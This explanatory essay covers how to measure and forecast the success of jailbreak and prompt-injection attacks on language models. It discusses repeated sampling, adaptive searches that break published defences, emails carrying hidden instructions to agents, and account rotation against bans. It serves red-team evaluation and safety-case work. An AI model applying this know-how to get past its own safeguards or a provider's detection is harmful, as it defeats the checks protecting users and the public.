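Suppose a search for better queries raises q, the probability that a sampled response is harmful, from 0.0001 to 0.02. The greedy response will probably still be a refusal, so the evaluator will record a failed attack. But an attacker who samples 100 responses to the improved query will get at least one harmful response 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the original query. Neither the search nor the sampling would achieve much alone, since a single sampled response to the improved query is harmful only 2% of the time.

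The researchers ran five search attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the intermediate queries, sampled responses to them, and compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing between search and sampling. With the same total computing, adding sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It also matched the success rate of the usual approach with as little as a hundredth of the computing. Both figures are best cases, but the researchers report consistent improvements over the standard attacks. They also found that including sampling can change how models rank by safety.

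They also found that many common search strategies had little effect on how harmful the model's responses were. Much of the success of some attacks that look like optimisation may therefore come from repeated sampling, which is much easier to forecast. Once a search has stopped, the query has a fixed q and the usual formula for repeated attempts applies, but it is hard to predict which q the search will reach.

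### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues found striking evidence against static tests when they attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and adapted it. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the judge.

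Several of the defences target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Two of these defences rely on special wording in the model's instructions. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a defence that trains the model on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Another defence runs the model a second time to detect hidden instructions. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge.

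Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures are not comparable across defences, because the benchmarks differ. They deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search against separate filters could also use the filters' confidence scores. The results show that someone with enough resources can find working attacks, but not how often a typical attacker will. The same is true of the 100% success rate in the human competition, because it combines the results of all the participants on a selected set of cases. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases.

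Adaptive attackers don't always succeed, at least on a limited budget. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tests a dataset for training models to handle conflicting instructions from sources with different levels of authority. In an exercise it reports, 127 remote workers refined their attacks for a cash reward.

| Model | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
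| Hardened version | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Hardened version with output monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training cut success per task by about two thirds, even though the attackers tried harder. This doesn't contradict the results on the 12 defences, because a paid worker with about 50 attempts is a much weaker opponent than an automated search with a large computing budget. In the first row, if the 33 attempts were independent and each had a 1.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. The measured rate of 36% is so close to this that the averages alone can't show whether the attackers improved as they went along.

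Even a strong adaptive test can miss the best attack. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts each. When the attacker was restricted to one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not explore it thoroughly.

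They define a model's worst-case robustness as its lowest survival rate over all classes of attack. A test that covers only some classes overestimates this rate unless it includes the class the model resists least. They therefore recommend reporting how many different techniques worked alongside the overall success rate. The two measures can conflict. In a comparison they cite, a search that concentrated on what already worked had a higher success rate than one that explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

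### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already met much of this problem with image-recognition models. A small change to an image's pixels can make a model mislabel it, and by 2018 many papers had proposed defences. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the true adversarial risk as the average loss when every image receives the worst allowed change. An evaluation replaces this worst change with whatever a particular attack finds, so it can only underestimate the risk. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack.

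Stronger attacks that don't need gradients (how steeply the output changes with each pixel) cut the accuracy of one defended classifier from 75% to below 10% and that of another from 75% to zero. But the accuracy of a classifier trained against strong attacks hardly dropped from its original 47%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences from a single 2018 conference relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be wrong.

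One group used extreme value theory to try to avoid depending on any particular attack. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how large a change to an image must be before the label can switch. Let g be the classifier's margin for the current label over a rival label, and let L be the fastest rate at which this margin can change near the image. No change smaller than g/L can switch the label to the rival. For example, if g is 2 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can switch it.

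L is hard to find because it is a maximum over all nearby images. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sampled 500 batches of 1,024 random nearby images and recorded the steepest gradient in each batch. They fitted these 500 maxima with the type of extreme value distribution that has a finite endpoint, and estimated L as that endpoint. The fits passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images.

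But a good fit didn't guarantee a valid bound. The researchers compared the scores with the smallest changes that a strong attack had found. On one of three large networks, the score was higher than the size of a successful change for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, so it was not a valid lower bound for those images. The researchers note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. On the other two networks, the score was too high for no more than 4% of images.

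Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable classifier. The output then changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient will be zero at every random sample, and the classifier will score as extremely robust. Replacing the jumps with short, steep ramps satisfies the theory's assumption of a finite maximum slope, but the ramps can be so narrow that a sample almost never hits one. Someone who gets a good score therefore can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the method has failed.

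Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they designed the score for developers who know how their own network works. A developer who knows about a rounding step can compute gradients as if it weren't there. They tested this on a large network with two such steps, coarser colours and image compression. With one kind of target label, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and 0.28, so the steps no longer inflated it.

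The reply deals well with steps that the developer knows about, but it does not answer the broader objection. A network can also have narrow steep regions that nobody put there, and random sampling can miss those just as easily. Red-team sampling has the same weakness, because a fitted tail describes the part of the distribution that produced the data, and an attacker looks for whatever the sample missed.

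### Why forecasts are still useful

A measured success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. Anyone with the same access can copy the testers' attack and make as many attempts, so the best attacker must do at least as well. If a test finds an ASR@100 of 60%, then apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the model is unsafe even if the test's attackers were unrealistic. A low rate does not show that the model is safe, because a better attacker might succeed more often. Forecasts for larger budgets are slightly less reliable as lower bounds than measurements, since a fitted curve can also overestimate the success rate, for instance when some requests have a p of zero.

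Many attackers probably also reuse known methods. Shukla and colleagues note that many supposedly new jailbreaks are rediscoveries. The main problem with such attackers is that they may use known methods in different proportions from the test. Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding that common benchmarks for AI agents cover only two to four of six classes of prompt injection, and that some classes were far more common in people's attacks on a live defence than in curated datasets. If a class makes up 2% of the test and 40% of real attacks, its queries are 20 times as likely in practice as in the test.

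This is easy to correct if the testers report each class separately. They can multiply each class's success rate by its share of real attacks and add the results. The correction fails only for classes that the test left out or barely sampled. Good data on what real attackers send would make the correction much more useful.

### Forecasting from an attacker's capability

Another approach is to forecast how success changes as attackers and targets become more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse. Each attacker used up to four methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the highest success rate for each pair.

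They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores after converting both to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)). The median relation across targets was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The researchers used this to forecast a human attacker's success rate, assuming that a person would score 0.898 on the exam. The formula gives a 64% success rate against a model that scores 0.80, 31% against one that matches the person's score, and 11% against one that scores 0.95. If the relation holds, human red teamers will gradually become less able to break the most capable models.

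There is fairly good evidence that the relation holds for new targets. A curve fitted to one family of open models closely predicted attack success against closed reasoning models not used in the fit. But exam scores are a poor measure of a developer's work on safety, and four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores implied, probably because of their safety training. The median relation also leaves out the models that fitted poorly.

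The assumption that a person's exam score measures their skill as an attacker is even more doubtful. People in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat the automated search by finding creative attacks, a skill that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one request to the next, which the paper's four methods don't fully capture.

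### Whether the trend survives a new method

The forecast explicitly assumes that current attack methods remain representative. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted each of their four methods separately, the curves kept the same general S-shape, but the stronger methods worked across larger capability gaps and had steeper curves.

If a new method raised the log-odds of success by 2 against every target, the forecast for the model that scores 0.95 would rise from 11% to 47%, although neither the attacker nor the target had become more capable. No one could have predicted that rise from the earlier data. In all four methods, a language model writes persuasive or deceptive text much as a person would, so even the fact that the S-shape held is evidence only for methods of that kind.

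Exam scores might also stop predicting attack success if models are trained specifically to attack, since a model with low scores could become a strong attacker. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained this way have so far often transferred poorly to newer targets.

Capable attackers may also invent better methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received existing attack algorithms and their results, and wrote new algorithms that they could test on a fixed computing budget. The best of these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Some developed on small, unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist it.

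These algorithms need access to the model's internals, so they are not direct evidence about attacks through an ordinary chat window. But they suggest that a trend with fixed methods leaves out part of the effect of capability, because a stronger attacker may both use each method better and have better methods. Capability trends therefore seem useful for predicting how well known methods will work against the next model, provided someone refits the curve whenever a clearly stronger method appears. They are a poor basis for saying that a model will stay safe for several years.

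### When extrapolation holds

The forecasts of ASR@N hold for an attacker who only samples if the queries come from the tested distribution, the model and any filters stay the same, and the attempts are as independent as the forecast assumes. A developer who records real attacks can check the first condition by training a classifier to distinguish them from test queries, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier is well calibrated and gives a query a 90% chance of being a real attack, that query is about nine times as likely in real attacks as in the test. If this ratio is in the hundreds for many recorded attacks, the forecast does not apply to them.

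To cover an attacker who learns, a test must include every method the attacker might choose, with enough attempts at each. An average pooled across methods is not enough, because it can understate how often this attacker succeeds. For example, one method might always work on half of the requests and never on the rest, while a second does the reverse. Each method succeeds 50% of the time, as does choosing between them at random, but an attacker who learns which method works on each request always succeeds. Testers should therefore estimate the success rate for every combination of method and request, and forecast from the highest rate for each request. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so they should measure the selected combinations again with fresh attempts.

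Forecasts from randomly sampled queries are not valid for an attacker who optimises, so testers have to run the attacker's search itself. They can treat one complete search, from a fresh start to a fixed computing limit, as a single attempt. Each request again has a definite success probability per search, and the usual statistics apply to repeated searches. For example, if 59 independent searches on a request all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success probability of another such search is 5%. This bound applies only to searches with the same algorithm, feedback and computing limit. Testers can repeat the searches at several limits to see whether longer ones succeed more often, but there is no established law for extrapolating the results to higher limits.

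A failed search can be strong evidence that a model is safe. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, and estimating real ones would require trying the same campaign on many models whose safety is already known.

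A new search method makes all of these estimates out of date for attackers who can use it. If the new method produces queries that the tested methods never would, R is infinite, and the only way to learn how well the new method works is to try it.

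## Attacker budgets, detection and how results are reported

Even an attacker who only repeats a method that testers have measured can make a limited number of attempts, and a forecast of ASR@N is useful only if N is close to that number. Money rarely limits it, since each attempt costs very little. Bans and the attacker's time are usually tighter limits, and few published success rates account for either.

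### Choosing N

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An attempt with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 2.4 cents, so 10,000 attempts at one request cost $240. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a lone novice with less than $30,000 to spend. At these prices, $30,000 would pay for 1.25 million attempts.

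Prompt injection can be even cheaper for the attacker, because the victim pays for the model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety document released with the model), Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. N is then the number of recipients whose AI agents read the email, and the attacker may need only one agent to obey.

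For attacks through a provider's own service, N is at most the number of accounts, times the attempts each can make per hour, times the hours available. At 100 attempts per hour, one account could make 33,600 attempts in two weeks. The attacker may have to divide these among many requests. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected someone developing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. With 30 requests, the attacker could make 1,120 attempts at each, so the relevant forecast is roughly ASR@1000.

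An attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy with a password, which either works or doesn't, but a novice who asks for technical instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Suppose 10,000 attempts produce 100 answers that look helpful, 10 of these are correct, and the attacker has time to try only three, picked at random. The chance that at least one is correct is 27%, although an expert judge would count the request as broken.

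Clymer and colleagues discuss penalising red teamers for wrong answers, to reflect the time that a real attacker would lose. In their main version, red teamers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and learn its score. This is more generous than real life, so it tends to overestimate the risk.

### Success before a ban

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), neither happens and the attacker is back in the starting position. The chance s of succeeding before a ban therefore satisfies

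s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) · s

which gives

s = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, s is about 9%. Without bans, the same attacker would eventually succeed. When both probabilities are small, s is close to p/(p + d), which depends only on their ratio. Doubling the ban rate d therefore lowers s about as much as halving p.

A ban rate works like a budget of random size, with an average of 1/d attempts. The ban comes at the N-th failure with probability d(1 − d)^(N−1), so the share of requests that succeed before a ban is

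the sum, over all N, of d(1 − d)^(N−1) · ASR@N

Testers can calculate this from a measured or forecast ASR@N curve. If p follows the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and d is 1%, the result is about 65%. That is lower than the ASR@100 of 74% because early bans reduce the success rate more than late bans increase it.

If an attacker has ten independent accounts and each succeeds with probability s = 9%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^10, or about 61%. This formula works for one request with a known p, but it overstates success when applied to a benchmark average. If p follows Beta(0.4, 4) across requests, the formula would turn the 65% average for one account into more than 99.9% for ten. The true figure is about 89%, because the requests on which the first account fails are mostly hard ones.

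An attacker's chance of success is much lower if the provider links accounts, for example through payment details or identity checks, and closes them together. The table shows the chance of success with ten accounts and the same p and d, if each ban has a fixed chance of closing all the remaining accounts.

| Chance that a ban closes the other accounts | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
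| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

In the last row, extra accounts don't help, even if the attacker uses all ten at once, because the first detection ends the attack.

Real detection systems respond more gradually. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the provider first suspends the account, then warns the user and finally bans the account. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of detection and the ban comes only at the third detection, the attacker's chance of success on one account rises from 9% to 25%.

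Detection can also lower p without a ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose p drops from 0.1% to 0.01% at the first detection and the attacker then makes another 1,000 attempts. The total chance of success is about 18%, compared with 67% if p had stayed at 0.1%.

The ban rate d is probably harder to estimate than the success rate p. Testers learn nothing about d if they switch bans off, but if they leave bans on, the test may end before they have measured p. Attackers can also make their queries look more innocent, which lowers d and may also change p.

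### Attack success at k attempts

Several of Anthropic's system cards include the success rate of prompt injection after k attempts, where k means the same as N. The Fable 5.1 card has results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its competitions and ran them in 37 scenarios.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
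| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at k = 15, with 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The Fable 5.1 figures come from only five successes in 7,124 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a single attempt is 0.02% to 0.16%, and the real uncertainty is probably wider because outcomes of attacks on the same scenario tend to be correlated. The figures for 10 and 15 attempts add little information, since with so few successes the estimate from counting subsets grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The average also combines settings with very different success rates. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface and 0.3% in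 coding tasks.

Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, so they are more dangerous than typical submissions. But participants wrote none of them against Fable 5.1. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than other models. The benchmark therefore estimates how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks written against other models, and new attacks tailored to it would probably succeed more often. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security.

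The same card includes tests with attackers who refine their attacks on the test scenarios. Anthropic notes that these tests may overstate the risk in one respect, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The attack success rate can rise a lot with larger values of k. VentureBeat reports, from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every scenario had a p of 17.8% and attempts were independent, 25 attempts would have been enough to pass 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

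The number of attempts, k, still varies between system cards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results for up to 100 attempts, whereas the Gray Swan results for Fable 5.1 stop at 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those for Opus 5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. But if each request got one attempt and every non-refusal counts as a success, Astra's ASR@10 on these attacks could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59%.

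### Public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition averaged about 510 attempts for every combination of model and scenario. If each attempt had an independent chance of success of only 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 510 attempts would be 92%.

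The attempts were not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The rate combines attempts by beginners and experts, and includes both first guesses and attacks that someone had refined for days. If participants stop attacking a scenario once they succeed, easy scenarios also contribute fewer attempts than hard ones. The rate is this crowd's average success per attempt, so it is a poor estimate of p for any particular attacker.

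Timing can distort comparisons between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, with 44 scenarios. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the measured success rate of attacks against it, probably because participants had already practised on other models. Comparing only attempts from the same period would remove part of this effect.

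### Expert hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, search for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting round a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures a model's resistance by how long the experts take to find one. According to a UK government summary, this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives 10 minutes and 7 hours for models six months apart. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

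Expert time includes the search for a better attack, which ASR@N leaves out. But search times vary a lot. If each of these figures came from one search and search times follow an exponential distribution, a 7-hour search is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average anywhere from 1.9 to 276 hours. Even so, under the same assumptions, two equally robust models would show an improvement this large only about 2% of the time, so some real progress is likely.

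The time one expert needs to find a jailbreak is also a poor guide to when the first one will appear after release. If search times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 7 hours, 100 people searching independently would find the first jailbreak after about four minutes on average. That is unrealistically fast because any search takes some minimum time, but a large crowd will still find one much sooner than a single expert.

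The result also depends on the topic. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a model can hide a category where it is weak.

In tests for Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), expert red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype defence and found no universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that drew answers to all ten forbidden queries. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would give a 95% upper bound of about one discovery per 1,000 hours. The prototype also refused too many harmless queries, so it might not have been practical to deploy.

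### From success rates to safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases based on safeguards. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs a case showing that its safeguards can withstand real attackers.

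In an example from Clymer and colleagues, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need for one misuse project, and red teamers try to get useful answers to them from the protected model. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

The developer measures bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks. In the detection model, with p = 0.1% and d = 1%, an attacker is banned ten times on average for each success. If replacing an account takes five hours, bans add 50 hours per request.

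Averages like this can mislead when p varies between requests. If p follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, the average of 1/p is infinite, because a few requests need an enormous number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues' curves avoid this problem because they show how many requests a red teamer fulfils within a given time.

The next step converts the extra time into risk. Let r be the number of requests fulfilled, Q the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade safeguards for all of them. The model assumes that

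P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q)

where P_pre(t) and P_post(t) are the chances that a project lasting time t succeeds without and with safeguards. For example, 60 requests at three per day take 20 days. If evading safeguards adds another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If the time that attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, the share who would continue that long falls from 51% to 7%.

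Annual risk is the expected number of projects per year, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the distribution of time spent. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system and compares the difference with a limit it set in advance.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the estimate cautious. Their red teamers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, earn money for successes and own no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests. The researchers still call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

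The extrapolation is probably the weakest part. Red teamers search for a limited time, so the developer has to extend their curves to longer searches. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing the tests throughout deployment, partly because this extrapolation is difficult.

### One reusable success

ASR@N counts how many requests an attack breaks, whether one method broke them all or each success was a separate stroke of luck. The difference matters to an attacker who needs 30 answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and each failure gets the account banned with probability d = 1%, 30 separate successes would take about 300 accounts. With a jailbreak that works half the time on any request and the same ban rate after failures, the attacker has a 74% chance of getting all 30 answers from a single account.

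Once someone posts a reusable jailbreak, other attackers no longer have to search for their own, so their outcomes stop being independent. The basic risk model treats misuse projects as independent, but Clymer and colleagues separately simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the limit because each project still takes a long time, so a developer who responds within one month would act in time. The three months depend on illustrative inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that a month would be too slow if attackers could cause large-scale harm within days.

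Anthropic has since proposed a scale, in a 2026 draft, for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. None of the four scores is a success rate, so a rare success may rate as severe if it reveals a method that many people could use.

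Testers can measure reuse directly by applying a successful method to the other requests, drawing fresh responses, and recording the share of requests it works on. Two models with the same ASR@100 of 60% pose very different risks if the best single method works on 2% of requests for one model and 55% for the other.

### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge whether a success rate applies to a particular attacker.

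| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attack distribution | the methods and their proportions, the model they were developed on, and whether each attempt used a new query |
| Sample | the number of requests K, how testers chose them, and the attempts per request n |
| Judge | the rates of false alarms and missed harm, with the number of responses that people checked |
| Extrapolation | the largest N measured, the largest N forecast, the fitted law and the interval |
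| Attacker | persistent, learning or optimising, with the assumed access, budget and ability to recognise a success |
| Safeguards | which filters were active, whether bans were switched on, and any estimate of d |
| Reuse | the largest share of requests that one method broke |

The judge's error rate matters especially when n is large. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models re-judged every apparent success. If each panel member independently flagged 1% of safe responses, a majority would flag only about 0.03%. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because language models may misread the same responses.

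Developers could also publish the number of successes and attempts for each request, without the text of any attack. Others could then calculate ASR@N for a different budget, fit another distribution, or add their own assumptions about bans.
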